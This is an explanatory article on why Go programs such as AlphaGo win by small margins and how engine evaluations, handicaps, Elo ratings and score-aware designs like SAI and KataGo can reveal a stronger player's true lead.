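# Measuring how far a stronger player is ahead when results hide the margin

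## What is hidden when a stronger player wins by half a point?

AlphaGo, a computer program developed by Google's DeepMind, plays the board game Go. On 23 May 2017, it beat Ke Jie, the 19-year-old who was then ranked first in the world, by half a point in the first of three games at the Future of Go Summit in Wuzhen, China. DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, called this "the closest margin possible", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer beats Chinese champion in game of Go*.

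A player who wins by half a point may be much stronger than the opponent. At the press conference after the game, Hassabis said that "AlphaGo always tries to maximize its probability of winning," VentureBeat reported. At every decision, the program takes the path it rates most certain to win, regardless of the margin. Such a program gains nothing by winning by twenty points instead of half a point, so its scores can understate its strength, possibly by a great deal. Measuring how much stronger it is than its opponent therefore requires evidence beyond the winning margin.

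Accounts differ on how close the game was. According to Sixth Tone's *Ke Jie, Humanity’s Last Hope, Loses to AlphaGo by Half a Point* (2017), neither side had a visible advantage when play stopped, and Ke did not know he had lost until the points were counted. Of the three hours each side was given, Ke had 13 minutes left and AlphaGo had about half its time. But in Garlock's *AlphaGo prevails over Ke Jie 9P in first round of 3-game match* (2017), the commentator Michael Redmond, who holds the top professional rank of 9 dan, thought AlphaGo was ahead from fairly early on, and the Go programmer Anders Kierulf thought Ke never had a real chance. Some of AlphaGo's moves shocked Ke. According to New Atlas' *Google's AI beats world's top-ranking Go player*, the program's makers said it played them to avoid risk, which sometimes meant giving up points.

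AlphaGo won the second game two days later, when Ke resigned after 155 moves. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, said in a press text from Google (2017) that the program's estimate was perfectly balanced for much of that game, with Ke if anything slightly ahead after the opening, and that it shifted towards a win for AlphaGo only near the end. If Redmond read the first game correctly, it may have been more one-sided than the second, even though Ke lost it by only half a point and resigned the second.

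Nobody could follow this up with a longer series or a handicap match against AlphaGo, because Hassabis and Silver (2017) announced in *AlphaGo's next move* that the summit had been the program's last match event.

### Scores, handicaps and engines

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid until neither wants to add another. Under the rules most engines use, each player then scores one point for every intersection their stones occupy or surround. Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White receives extra points called komi. In Wuzhen, AlphaGo played White with a komi of 7.5 points, and the half point ruled out a tie. AlphaGo's half-point win means that Ke held 184 points on the board and AlphaGo 177, which komi raised to 184.5. If one of AlphaGo's points on the board had gone to Ke instead, Ke would have won by a point and a half.

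Many games end before the points are counted, because a player who sees no way to win resigns. Every game in AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, ended by resignation. As VentureBeat pointed out, this is why nobody saw the program's small margins until 2017.

When players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and places handicap stones on the board before play begins. Amateur ranks follow the handicaps, so a 3-dan who gives a 1-dan two stones should win about half of their games. By convention, a "one stone" handicap means that the weaker player moves first, with no extra stone on the board, and White gets no komi, or only half a point to break ties.

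A chess game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, so it has no margin, but players and engines measure an advantage during play in pawn units. A pawn is worth 1, a knight or bishop about 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. An evaluation of +1.5 means that a side's advantage is roughly equivalent to being a pawn and a half up. In the usual chess handicap, called material odds, the stronger side starts without one or more of its pieces.

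An engine is a program that evaluates positions and chooses moves. Modern Go engines combine a neural network with a search, and *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes how this works in the open-source engine KataGo. The engine builds a tree of possible continuations from the position on the board. On each pass, it starts from that position and follows the tree down, choosing at each branch the move with the highest sum of two numbers. One is the average predicted result of the positions already examined beyond that move. The other is a bonus that is larger for moves the network rates as promising and shrinks as the engine visits them more often. At the end of each pass, the engine adds one new position to the tree and the network evaluates it. In Wu's test matches, KataGo made about 1,600 passes per move.

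The search produces a win probability, the engine's estimate of the chance that a side wins from the position. AlphaGo had a network for this purpose, according to Okun, who reported from Wuzhen for American Go players. KataGo's network also predicts the final difference in points, or score lead. A small lead can carry a higher win probability than a large one. Half a point is as good as a certain win when there is nothing left to play for, while a lead of ten points in the opening may still leave real doubt.

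Wu added the score to the program's training because a win or loss gives only one noisy bit of information about a whole game. That result follows from more detailed quantities, the difference in points and the ownership of each intersection. When Wu removed these training targets, the program needed roughly 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. People who try to infer a player's strength from wins and losses also get only one noisy bit per game.

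Ratings nevertheless start from results. The Elo system, which began in chess, gives every player a number, and the difference d between two players' numbers predicts the expected score E of the higher-rated one:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. Because draws count, course notes from the University at Buffalo use the term "points expectation" instead of win probability. A rating difference of 200 points gives an expected score of about 0.76, and 400 points give 0.91. A match result can also be converted into a rating gap with d = 400 × log₁₀(E / (1 − E)), where E is the score and d is the gap. KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo, an engine from Facebook, which is a score of 0.5975 and a gap of 69 points. Wu gives the uncertainty as 36 points either way, so even after 400 games the true gap could be anywhere from about 33 to 105 points.

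The margin appears nowhere in this formula. AlphaGo's half-point win over Ke counts as 1, exactly like the game in which Ke resigned.

### Yudkowsky's conjecture

The suspicion that a strong program's advantage might be invisible predates the game in Wuzhen. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote an essay about it in March 2016, while AlphaGo was beating Lee Sedol in Seoul, and the Future of Life Institute republished it a few days later. Professionals of 8 and 9 dan who analysed the first two games had thought that Lee stood well for a long time and that the game "eventually" shifted to AlphaGo. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, proposed that there may have been no shift. Lee may instead have made a series of subtly imperfect moves that each lowered his chances a little, while the position still looked even to humans. Yudkowsky added that, as far as anyone could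 tell from the games, AlphaGo might have won even after giving Lee a one-stone handicap, which by the convention above amounts to little more than giving up komi.

The conjecture depends on two suppositions. The first is that a program can maximise its chance of winning without building a visible lead in territory, which human players had always treated as the natural way to win. The second is that professionals could not read the advantage that was actually on the board. If only the first were true, margins would be small but a good commentator would still see that the game was safe, much as Redmond seems to have done in Wuzhen. The second is much harder to establish.

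Yudkowsky supported the conjecture with a rule of inference. If a professional thinks move X is best and AlphaGo plays Y, he argued, we should conclude that X was worse than the professional believed or that Y was better, not that AlphaGo blundered. He compared a professional who spots AlphaGo's mistakes to someone who spots an exploitable pattern in share prices by eye. The rule allowed AlphaGo to play imperfectly, as long as humans could not detect its mistakes. But the rule is sound only for a player already known to be far superior, and part of what the conjecture was meant to settle was whether AlphaGo was such a player in March 2016. The rule was safer to apply to chess engines, which had been far stronger than any human for years.

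He did not accuse AlphaGo of hiding its strength. It had trained against itself and probably had no model of human beings, so it played Lee as it would have played another AlphaGo. If its strength was hard to see, this was an accidental result of how Go works and how human professionals lose to better players. They hold on to territory, which they understand, while giving away winning chances they do not understand.

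Then Lee won the fourth game. According to The Christian Science Monitor, he said he had exploited weaknesses such as the program's poor response to surprises. Hassabis later spoke of a gap in the program's knowledge. Yudkowsky added a note to his essay saying that the loss at least partly invalidated it. He now thought the near-even boards might be a quirk of the search algorithm rather than a sign of play too efficient for humans to follow. He described AlphaGo as "superhuman with bugs", meaning that most of its stupid-looking moves were too clever for people to understand, but a few really were stupid. He did not conclude that the program was only slightly better than Lee.

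Yudkowsky also proposed a test. He predicted that in a few years there would be several Go engines of unambiguously superhuman strength, and that their analysis would show what had happened in those games. Such engines now exist, and whether their analysis supports him depends on how well the professionals of 2016 judged the positions.

### Three ways to be ahead

Even a perfect analysis of the Lee and Ke games would leave a question of definition, because "how far ahead" can mean at least three things. It can mean the expected score in even games, which the Elo formula converts into rating points. Even games are games without a handicap in which the players alternate colours. The alternation matters in chess, which has no komi: *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* finds that *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*

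's own database of tournament games gives White an edge worth about 35 Elo points.

It can also mean the break-even handicap, the head start at which both sides would win half the games, or the difference in average error. To measure error, a reference engine, the program whose evaluations serve as the standard, calculates how much each move in the games loses compared with the best move available.

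Suppose two Go players make 120 moves each, komi exactly offsets the advantage of moving first, and an engine that never errs is used to measure their mistakes. The stronger player loses an average of 0.10 points per move and the weaker player loses 0.15. Over a whole game, these errors average 12 points for the stronger player and 18 for the weaker, so the stronger player finishes 6 points ahead on average. Giving the weaker player a 6-point head start would make the games even.

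That does not determine the expected score, which also depends on how widely the results of single games scatter around the average. If the results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 points, the stronger player wins about 84 games in 100, a gap of about 290 Elo points. With the same errors and handicap but a standard deviation of 30 points, the player wins only 58 in 100, and the gap shrinks to about 55 Elo points.

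European Go ratings provide a real example of this. From 1998, the European Go Database used a formula for official ratings that has since been replaced. Under that formula, a 20-kyu player, who is not far above a beginner, could expect to win about 40 per cent of even games against an opponent one grade stronger, while a top amateur could expect to win only about 20 per cent. One grade is roughly one stone in both cases, but on the Elo scale described above, that stone is worth about 70 points for the 20-kyu player and 240 for the top amateur. Strong players are steadier, and they turn a small advantage into a win more reliably.

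Average error and the break-even handicap no longer match when the stronger side plays only for the win. Suppose the weaker player in the example now gives up 0.30 points per move, or 36 in a game, so that the stronger player would normally win by 24, and suppose the stronger player is a program like AlphaGo. Once the game is safe, the program makes slack moves, which give up points without endangering the win, until its 24-point margin has shrunk to half a point. Its errors now add up to 35.5 points, or 0.296 per move, against 0.300 for its opponent, so a grader who counts points will judge the two players equal.

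If perfect play by both sides leads to a tie, every point of the final margin comes from an error, so the margin always equals the difference between the two players' total errors. Adding up the points lost on each move therefore cannot recover a lead that the winner deliberately gave up. A grader can count losses in win probability instead. Slack moves then don't count as errors, but neither do the loser's mistakes once the game is decided.

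A handicap avoids this problem. With 24 points to make up, the program has no lead to give up and must play for every point until the end. But the break-even handicap depends on who receives it. DeepMind had measured handicaps between versions of its own program, and Silver told the audience in Wuzhen that the version facing Ke was three stones stronger than the one that had beaten Lee. According to Okun, he warned that a stone measured between programs is not necessarily worth a stone against human players. Professionals suggested that this is because an AlphaGo that receives three stones starts well ahead, plays slackly, and gives its opponent ample opportunity to catch up. If they were right, the three-stone figure overstates the handicap the stronger version could give a human who tried to keep every point.

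## Why does a system that plays for certainty win by so little?

Let M be the final margin of a game, positive if the program wins and negative if it loses. Until the game ends M is uncertain, and each move open to the program leads to a different spread of possible margins. A program that played for territory would choose the move with the highest expected margin, E(M). AlphaGo chooses the move with the highest P(M > 0), its chance of winning. If the possible margins follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

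P(M > 0) = Φ(μ/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Only the ratio of lead to uncertainty counts, so halving the uncertainty is worth as much as doubling the lead.

Suppose a program can choose between a safe line of play, with a mean lead of 2 points and a standard deviation of 1, and a greedy line, with a mean lead of 10 and a standard deviation of 8. The safe line wins with probability Φ(2), or about 97.7 per cent, and the greedy line with probability Φ(1.25), or about 89.4 per cent. A program that maximises its chance of winning takes the safe line, giving up eight points on average to cut its risk of losing from 10.6 to 2.3 per cent. With the same standard deviation, the greedy line would need a mean lead of 16 points to win as often.

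If one player always reached the safe line against some opponent and another always reached the greedy line, the Elo formula would put the safe player about 650 Elo points above that opponent and the greedy player about 370 above. The safe player, who wins games by 2 points, would be rated about 280 Elo points higher than the greedy player.

A program that is behind makes the opposite choice. A quiet line with a mean margin of −2 and a standard deviation of 1 wins only 2.3 per cent of the time, while a wild one with a mean of −10 and a standard deviation of 8 wins 10.6 per cent. The program therefore chooses the wild line and, when that fails, loses by more than it had to.

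Irpan, an AI researcher who wrote about each game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol as it happened, called the safe choice "consolidation". A consolidating move might give up points but force a sequence of replies that leaves less in doubt. Irpan advised readers to suspect consolidation whenever a program gives away points and then wins. This gives the program too much credit, because a program can also lose points without making its win any safer.

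### Points lost for nothing

If a program leads by 20 points late in the game, and the standard deviation of the change in its lead over the rest of the game is 2 points, it can give up 10 points and still be five standard deviations ahead. The extra risk of losing is about one game in 3.5 million. A search of a few thousand positions can't detect a difference that small, so it rates a move that gives up the 10 points the same as one that keeps them. If the lead were only one point, giving it up would cut the chance of winning from 69 to 50 per cent, which the search would detect immediately.

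When several moves have the same predicted chance of winning, KataGo's search divides its visits among them roughly in proportion to the ratings the network gave them before the search began, as Wu points out. The program therefore tends to play the move the network already rated highest, which is often good but does not always keep the most points. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2018), in *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go*, constructed a 7-by-7 position in which White leads by 14.5 points after komi. Every legal move wins, even a pass, but only one wins by the maximum. Their networks still chose that move more than 90 per cent of the time when playing only to win. In three other positions with more than one winning move, they chose the best one less reliably.

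Occasional lapses are enough to shrink a margin. The leader cannot add to its lead unless the opponent errs, so when it chooses indifferently among winning moves, it can only lose points. It stops losing them when the lead is so small that losing another would endanger the win. At the very end of a game, when nothing is uncertain, it stops only when the lead is down to about half a point.

Master, a version of AlphaGo, played 60 games against top professionals early in 2017. Michael Redmond, the professional who commented on the first Ke Jie game, told the American Go E-Journal that Master had an early advantage in almost all of them, but also a "disturbing habit of losing several points in the endgame" and winning by the smallest possible margin. Trading points for safety is a poor explanation for these late losses if the game is already safe.

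DeepMind then published games that AlphaGo had played against itself. Redmond found that the program had changed dramatically since Master, but some games still ended with a half-point margin. In the American Go E-Journal's *Redmond Reviews* (2020), he said that game 44 had two big groups in danger and several complicated fights, then suddenly ended with "a half point difference of course". Self-play is weaker evidence of slack moves, however, because two copies of one program ought to finish close together. In game 4, which Redmond discussed in the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo-AlphaGo Game 4*, the territory was very close throughout and correct play led to a half-point difference, so neither side had a large lead to lose.

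Game 10 is harder to classify. White was ahead at move 113 and the game looked ready for a peaceful endgame, but by move 121 White had given away about 20 points in an unexpected trade, according to the American Go E-Journal's *Redmond Reviews* (2017). The trade could have been insurance, indifference or a mistake. Redmond thought it transformed the game, which counts against indifference. Settling the question would require an engine to compare White's win probability before and after the trade. A rise would point to insurance, no change to indifference, and a fall to a mistake.

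### Is it really for nothing?

In *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame*, a 2017 discussion on a Go forum, Spight and Novack disagreed about whether a program errs when it passes up points but still wins. Novack held that the right move is always the one with the highest chance of winning, and that humans count points only because they cannot calculate that chance. Spight replied that programs cannot calculate it either, and that the number they produce depends on their own simulated games and networks. His example was move 264 of the fifth game against Lee Sedol, where AlphaGo chose a one-point endgame play when one worth 1.25 points was available. AlphaGo still won, and may not even have lost a point, but in a different position the same choice could have lost the game.

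Wu, who posts on the forum as lightvector, thought both sides were largely right. Programs do give up points for no gain without having proved that they can spare them. Zen, a leading program before AlphaGo, lost games this way. It misjudged one part of the board, gave away points elsewhere because it seemed to be winning, and then needed them. But giving away points never lost a game without a misjudgement as well. Strong engines kept the habit for so long because programmers gained more strength for their effort by correcting misjudgements than by refining endgame play.

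A slack move therefore suggests that the program estimates it is ahead, but the estimate can be wrong. Redmond suspected such an error in a game between Master and its successor, AlphaGo Zero. In the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Zero-AlphaGo Master* (2017), he felt that Master was "closing up shop" as if it were winning, and wondered whether it had misread a 60-move sequence.

### When every move loses

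Win probability is just as poor a guide when a program is losing badly. If every move has almost no chance of winning, the search again can't distinguish between moves, and a program that looked superhuman can start to play like a beginner.

*Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?*, a discussion involving Novack and Wu (lightvector), describes how programs that estimated their chances by playing out simulated games got worse as they fell behind. Wu observed that they usually coped well at an estimate of about 40 to 50 per cent, complicating the game a little. At 30 to 45 per cent, when the real chance might be 5 to 20 per cent, they often played badly. The simulated opponents blundered much more than real ones, so the programs set traps that no strong player would fall into. Below 30 per cent the game was usually lost. Novack objected that a move with a 0.01 per cent chance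 is still better than resigning. Wu agreed for positions that were truly lost, but the problem was in the middle range, where patient play could still have won some games.

Irpan explained AlphaGo's collapse in the fourth game against Lee in a similar way. The program answered Lee's move 78 wrongly, its estimated chance of winning had dropped by move 87, and it then made a series of awful moves that helped only if Lee missed an obvious reply. Irpan had seen the same thing in a noughts-and-crosses program. When it faced two threats and could block only one, it blocked neither and built a row of two elsewhere, because it could avoid losing only if the opponent wasted a turn. Irpan called these accounts of AlphaGo's collapse theories that nobody was likely to confirm.

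A handicap puts the stronger side behind from the first move, which removes the slack moves. But a program trained only on wins and losses may then play below its usual strength, which would make the measured break-even handicap too small. Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu developed KataGo, wrote on its blog that without a second signal such as the score, programs like AlphaZero "lose any idea of how to play" once every move seems almost certain to lose.

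### Changing the komi inside the program

Rewarding a program for its score, the obvious remedy, makes it weaker. A move with a 20 per cent chance of winning by 60 points and an 80 per cent chance of losing by 5 has an expected margin of 8 points. A search that averages scores would prefer it to a certain win by half a point. Morandin and his co-authors gave this as the reason the strongest programs learned from wins and losses. Wu reported that programmers had tried many versions of expected score and found them all clearly worse.

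Dynamic komi was an early way around this problem. The program changes the komi only in its own calculations. If it is 20 points ahead, it calculates as though the opponent had about 20 extra points. The position then looks even, so a move that loses two points noticeably lowers its estimated chance of winning. If it is far behind, it gives itself extra points in the calculation and removes them as the game goes on, which lets it wait for mistakes as a strong human would. *Igo Hatsuyōron 120 and Go-Playing Programs*, about using programs from 2009 to 2011 to study a notoriously hard Go problem, recommends adjusting the komi because those programs played best when the position seemed balanced.

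The objection is that a program trying to win by 20 points may take risks it does not need to take just to win. *One last rumination on dynamic komi*, a message from Stefan to a mailing list for Go programmers, suggested a compromise that uses points only to choose between moves with nearly equal winning chances. The program first searches with the real komi. If the best moves are almost tied, it searches again with a changed komi, but considers only the tied moves. It repeats this until one move stands out.

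Around 2011, the developers of Pachi, an open-source engine, tested several forms of dynamic komi on the full board. The most successful version raised the opponent's imaginary komi by a point when the estimated chance of winning exceeded 50 per cent, and lowered it by a point when the estimate fell below 45 per cent. In even games against Pachi without dynamic komi, it won 54 per cent at fast speeds and 58 to 59 per cent with 20 or 30 minutes per game. Another version, which set the komi from the average score of simulated games, won only 46 per cent. Because the successful version kept its estimated chance of winning near one half, its imaginary komi also served as a running estimate of its lead.

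### SAI: learning the whole curve

Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, built the changing komi into the network. An AlphaGo-style network produces one win probability for each position, at a fixed komi. SAI's network produces two numbers, α and β, which give the chance of winning with any number x of extra points:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α + k + x)))

Here k is the komi, positive for White and negative for Black, and α is the expected lead on the board. The number β sets how steeply the chance of winning rises with each point, so it is low in an open position and high in a settled one.

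On the curve, one extra point changes the estimated win probability p by about β × p × (1 − p). The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99. With the same β, an extra point therefore changes the estimate about 25 times less when the program's estimated chance of winning is 99 per cent than when it is 50 per cent.

One win or loss cannot determine two numbers, so the developers took positions from finished games, reset the komi so that each position looked even, and had the program play on from there. The training data thus included many lopsided positions with a komi that left the result in doubt.

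The setting λ controls how strongly SAI plays for points. At λ = 0, SAI uses the ordinary win probability. At higher values, it averages its chances of winning over a range of imaginary handicaps, from none up to one that makes the game closer to even. Suppose SAI leads by 10 points after komi and β is 0.5. At λ = 0, its win probability is 99.3 per cent, and a move that loses a point lowers this by only 0.4 percentage points. At λ = 0.5, the range runs up to a handicap of 7.8 points, and the same move lowers the average by about 3.8 percentage points. A second setting, μ, removes the smallest handicaps from the range, which makes SAI play even more strongly for points.

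The developers tested this on a 9-by-9 board with three strong networks and some weaker ones, playing 400 games for each combination of settings. The weakest opponent, W3, played better than a strong amateur but below professional level. The table shows the strong networks' results as White against W3. In the last three rows, SAI played for points only when its estimated chance of winning was above 50 per cent.

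| How SAI played | Games won | Average margin in the games it won |
|---|---|---|
| Only to win (λ = 0, μ = 0) | 97.2% | 7.5 points |
| Mildly for points (λ = 0.5, μ = 0) | 97.7% | 17.7 points |
| More strongly for points (λ = 1, μ = 0) | 95.5% | 23.5 points |
| Greedily (λ = 1, μ = 0.5) | 90.7% | 36.2 points |

These results separate the two reasons the program gives up points. It gained the first ten extra points without losing any more games, so the ordinary program had been giving them up only because its goal didn't reward keeping them. Going from 23.5 to 36.2 points lost it almost five more games in every hundred, so there it was giving up safety for points. The loss was larger against equally strong opponents. White's share of wins fell from 69 to 51 per cent when SAI played the whole game with the setting in the table that favours points most.

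A larger margin does not necessarily measure strength more accurately. *SAI* reports that games between the strong networks as White and W3 were about even when komi was 0.5 instead of 7.5. The break-even handicap was therefore about 7 points, much less than the 17.7 or 23.5 points by which SAI could win. W3 also played only to win, so once it was behind it probably took risks or played aimlessly, losing points it would have kept in a close game. The average margin also depended on colour. When the strong networks played only to win, they won 97.2 per cent of their games against W3 with either colour, but by an average of 17.4 points as Black and 7.5 as White.

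Ranking two engines by margin can put the one with worse results first, as a blind test showed. The developers had Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero, play White in 200 games against W3, and it won them all. A SAI network playing for points won 194 of 200. Two strong amateurs then scored 20 wins by each program without knowing which program had played them. SAI's average margin was 16.0 points and Leela Zero's was 6.3. The amateurs found no inferior moves by the winner in 18 of SAI's games and 11 of Leela Zero's.

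In one match, SAI's developers could compare a small winning margin with the handicaps SAI could overcome. Oh Chimin, a Korean amateur of about professional strength, played five games against SAI, which was set to play only to win. SAI won the first, an even game, by 2.5 points. It then won despite handicaps of 2 and 4 points, lost with a handicap of 6, and won with the same handicap after switching colours. The developers' analysis indicated that SAI began playing inferior moves at move 20 of the first game. Five games are too few to determine the break-even handicap, and Oh missed a winning sequence in the third, but the results suggest that SAI's advantage was larger than 2.5 points.

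### KataGo: a price for every point

Pachi and some other early programs gave the score a small weight, 4 per cent in Pachi's case, in the value of each simulated game. KataGo uses the same idea with a much better estimate of the score. Its network predicts a standard deviation as well as a score lead, and the search maximises the sum of two terms. A win counts 1 and a loss −1. The score adds

c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b)

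where x is the final score from the program's side, b is the width of the board, and x₀ is the score that the network predicts at the start of the search. Wu set the weight c to 0.5 for the first two days of KataGo's main training run and to 0.4 after that.

On a full board with c = 0.4, one point more than expected is worth about 0.7 percentage points of win probability. Ten points are worth about 6, and no score can add more than 20. The arctangent curve flattens far from x₀, so KataGo has little reason to try for a huge but unlikely score. Because x₀ moves with the predicted score, the curve is always steepest at the current lead. If x₀ stayed at zero, a point would count only about a tenth as much for a side 60 points ahead, and KataGo would go back to playing slack moves.

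KataGo still gives up points for safety. In the example at the start of this section, the win term is about 0.95 for the safe line and 0.79 for the greedy one. The score term can make up at most about 0.1 of that 0.16 gap, so KataGo would also take the safe line and win by two points. If both lines were certain to win, it would take the one with more points.

Wu added the score term to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and playing with a handicap. He did not do a comparison training run that removed only this term, so his runs do not show how many points it saves or whether it makes KataGo win less often.

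### Reading the final score

AlphaGo or Leela Zero may win by half a point whatever the size of its advantage. A bigger win may mean that the opponent resigned before the program had given up points, or that the opponent gambled and lost. With dynamic komi, the imaginary komi in the middle of the game is a better guide to the lead than the final score. When SAI plays for points, its margin shows much of the lead that would be hidden if it were indifferent to the score, but against W3 that margin was more than twice the break-even handicap.

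KataGo's score is the most informative of these when the game was close until late, because KataGo plays for points as well as the win and its opponent has had less time to play badly from a lost position. It is a poor measure of the break-even handicap when one side fell far behind early. For a game between two other programs, KataGo can estimate the score lead at the moment the win became nearly certain, before the slack moves began. This estimate is closer to the winner's real lead than the final count is, if KataGo evaluates the position correctly.

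## How well can human experts judge a stronger player's positions?

When AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016, the public had no strong engine to consult and relied on professional commentators. According to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016), two 9-dan players commented in English, Michael Redmond on DeepMind's channel and Kim Myungwan on the American Go Association's. If such players can read a position correctly, they can say who was ahead, and by how much, before the leader began to give points away, so slack moves hide very little.

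Lee himself misjudged AlphaGo before the match. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match* recounts that he studied the five games in which the program had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, in October 2015, and expected to win 5–0 or 4–1. His reading of those games may have been reasonable, since AlphaGo made visible mistakes in them and modern engines suggest that Fan outplayed it in parts of the middlegame. But the program trained for five more months before the match, so Lee had judged a weaker version than the one he faced.

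### The first three games

In *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion*, Chouard (2016) described watching the first game beside Hassabis and Silver. About three hours in, Hassabis passed his phone to other Google executives, and their smiles showed that they were fairly sure of winning. DeepMind's engineers could see AlphaGo's evaluation of the position, but the commentators couldn't and remained unsure who was ahead until just before Lee resigned, half an hour later. Near the end, Redmond called the game "very close" while Hassabis shook his head. One viewer recalled that Redmond had expected Lee to win by a clear margin.

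Kim seems to have done better. Another viewer remembered Kim being fairly sure that AlphaGo would win once the fighting in the lower right corner had ended. When the program then made a move that lost about a point and a half, Kim guessed that it could give up those points and still win.

Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) reported on the day that the players had been neck and neck for the whole game. But according to Go Magic, modern engines show AlphaGo comfortably placed from very early on, with a lead that widened after the first fight, while commentators were calling the position comfortable for Lee. Redmond's error was therefore much larger than noticing a late turn a few moves late. Some of AlphaGo's moves made the game easier to misjudge. *Match of the Century, Sedol Lee vs AlphaGo* (Gwak, 2016) singled out a "loose" move 80 that let Lee take a large area in the lower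 left. Lee was satisfied with this, and then AlphaGo attacked elsewhere with move 102.

In the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 was a shoulder hit on the fifth line, a diagonal move that players normally use nearer the edge. It seemed to give Lee territory. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016) describes how Redmond thought at first that someone had relayed the move wrongly. The essay also cites an expert commentary that put Lee ahead for several stretches afterwards, although AlphaGo's own evaluation reportedly showed AlphaGo steadily ahead in the last quarter. According to the American Go E-Journal, Hassabis said that the program's evaluation had pointed to a win from about the midpoint, when the professional commentators could not tell who was leading.

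Yoo Changhyuk, a Korean 9-dan, told Google that Lee had played safely into the endgame and probably lost through mistakes in overtime, when he had a minute for each move. If AlphaGo's evaluation was right, Lee was already losing well before then. Lee's own account is closer to AlphaGo's evaluation than to Yoo's. In American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016), he called the game "a very clear loss" and said he had never felt ahead. He had also traced his defeat in the first game to an early mistake. Lee made these remarks after he knew the results, and at press conferences, where modesty is customary. Still, he placed his problems earlier in the games than the commentators did.

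In the third game, AlphaGo built a large territory, and Irpan wrote at the time that many professionals thought Lee could have resigned well before he did. Lee played on to test how the program handled complications. Professionals could evidently recognise a large lead without an engine when it consisted of territory they could count.

### The fifth game, move by move

In September 2016, DeepMind published commentaries on all five games between AlphaGo and Lee, including AlphaGo's real-time assessments (American Go E-Journal, 2016). The commentary on the last game in *Challenge Match* (Fan, Gu and Zhou, 2016) gives enough figures to compare AlphaGo's estimates with people's judgments. Fan Hui wrote it after watching Lee, who played Black, at the board.

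| After move | AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning | State of the game, according to Fan |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 56% | Lee appears to have claimed considerable territory |
| 68 | Above 70% | Lee has captured a group and looks pleased |
| 80 | 76% | Lee has just chosen safety over a run into the centre |
| 90 | 84% | Lee has realised that he is in trouble |
| 106 | 86% | Lee faces a very difficult game |
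| 144 | 92% | AlphaGo's lead is small in points but secure |

The largest disagreement came from a fight that began around move 48. Several live commentators had found a way for AlphaGo's stones to escape, which would have more or less decided the game. AlphaGo instead exchanged move 58 for Lee's 59, and the stones died. Fan thought AlphaGo might be repeating the blunders that had lost it the fourth game. When he studied the data afterwards, he found that AlphaGo's estimate had barely changed.

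The dead stones were still useful to White. Earlier, Black could have refuted AlphaGo's next move, at the bottom of the board, but now the same refutation would have let White connect to the dead stones and bring them back to life. Black could not use it, so White gained a large profit at the bottom and a strong wall facing the centre. Captured stones are easy to count, but their effect on a fight elsewhere on the board is harder to judge, and the capture gave Lee a visible reason to think he was ahead.

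This probably affected how he played. At move 79 Lee made his group safe when he could have extended into the centre. Fan thought Lee would have extended in nine games out of ten from that position, and that he held back mainly because of his feeling of superiority. AlphaGo also recommended that Black extend, which would have left the result uncertain. By the program's estimate Lee had less than a 30 per cent chance of winning and needed that uncertainty, but he played as if he were protecting a lead.

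Google reported that day that the game was close until the very end and that commentators went back and forth about who was ahead. Redmond agreed that it was hard to say when AlphaGo had been ahead or behind. The score was in fact close. Fan also wrote that the gap was small, and Irpan relayed an estimate that AlphaGo would have won by 2.5 points if Lee had not resigned. The commentators misjudged how safe that small lead was.

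The chance of winning, Φ(μ/σ), depends on both the expected lead μ and the standard deviation σ of the points still to be won or lost. If AlphaGo's lead at move 144 was 2.5 points, a 92 per cent chance of winning implies a standard deviation of about 1.8 points for the rest of the game. A commentator who counted the same lead but expected a standard deviation of 6 points would give the program only a 66 per cent chance. Professionals can therefore agree with an engine about the score and still describe a nearly decided game as open.

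### The fourth game and move 78

For most of the fourth game, the professionals' judgments matched the engines' evaluations. Google reported that AlphaGo, playing Black, held a strong position for the first half, and Go Magic puts its lead at roughly ten points. The forum post *Revisiting Lee Sedol’s match 4 “God move” with Leela Zero* found that a small version of Leela Zero gave Black a more than 80 per cent chance of winning at move 77.

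Lee then wedged a stone between Black's stones in the centre. In a statement reproduced by History of Information, Google later estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move. Engines devote little of their search to moves that look so unlikely, and in the forum test Leela Zero never examined this one in about five million passes.

AlphaGo answered badly, and Hassabis wrote during the game that the program had made its mistake on move 79. WGBH's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores a Win Against Computer* (2016) reports him saying that its value network, which estimates the chance of winning, gave about 70 per cent at that point and "then dived on move 87". For those eight moves, an observer who could see AlphaGo's estimates would have been misled about its position.

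Professionals had different views of move 78. Irpan reported that the Chinese 9-dan Gu Li called it "God's move", and Redmond told Google that it was brilliant and had enabled Lee to win. But someone replying in the Leela Zero thread recalled that some live commentators thought the move failed if Black answered at L10 instead of K10, where AlphaGo played. apetresc (2016), in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, raised the same possibility on another forum within hours. Others in that discussion had heard that Gu Li and Ke Jie had found continuations that favoured Lee.

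According to *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016), Redmond kept studying the position and by the next day was convinced that the move did not work. DeepMind's researchers were still trying to understand their program's error, and they went through the key points with him after the game and again over breakfast.

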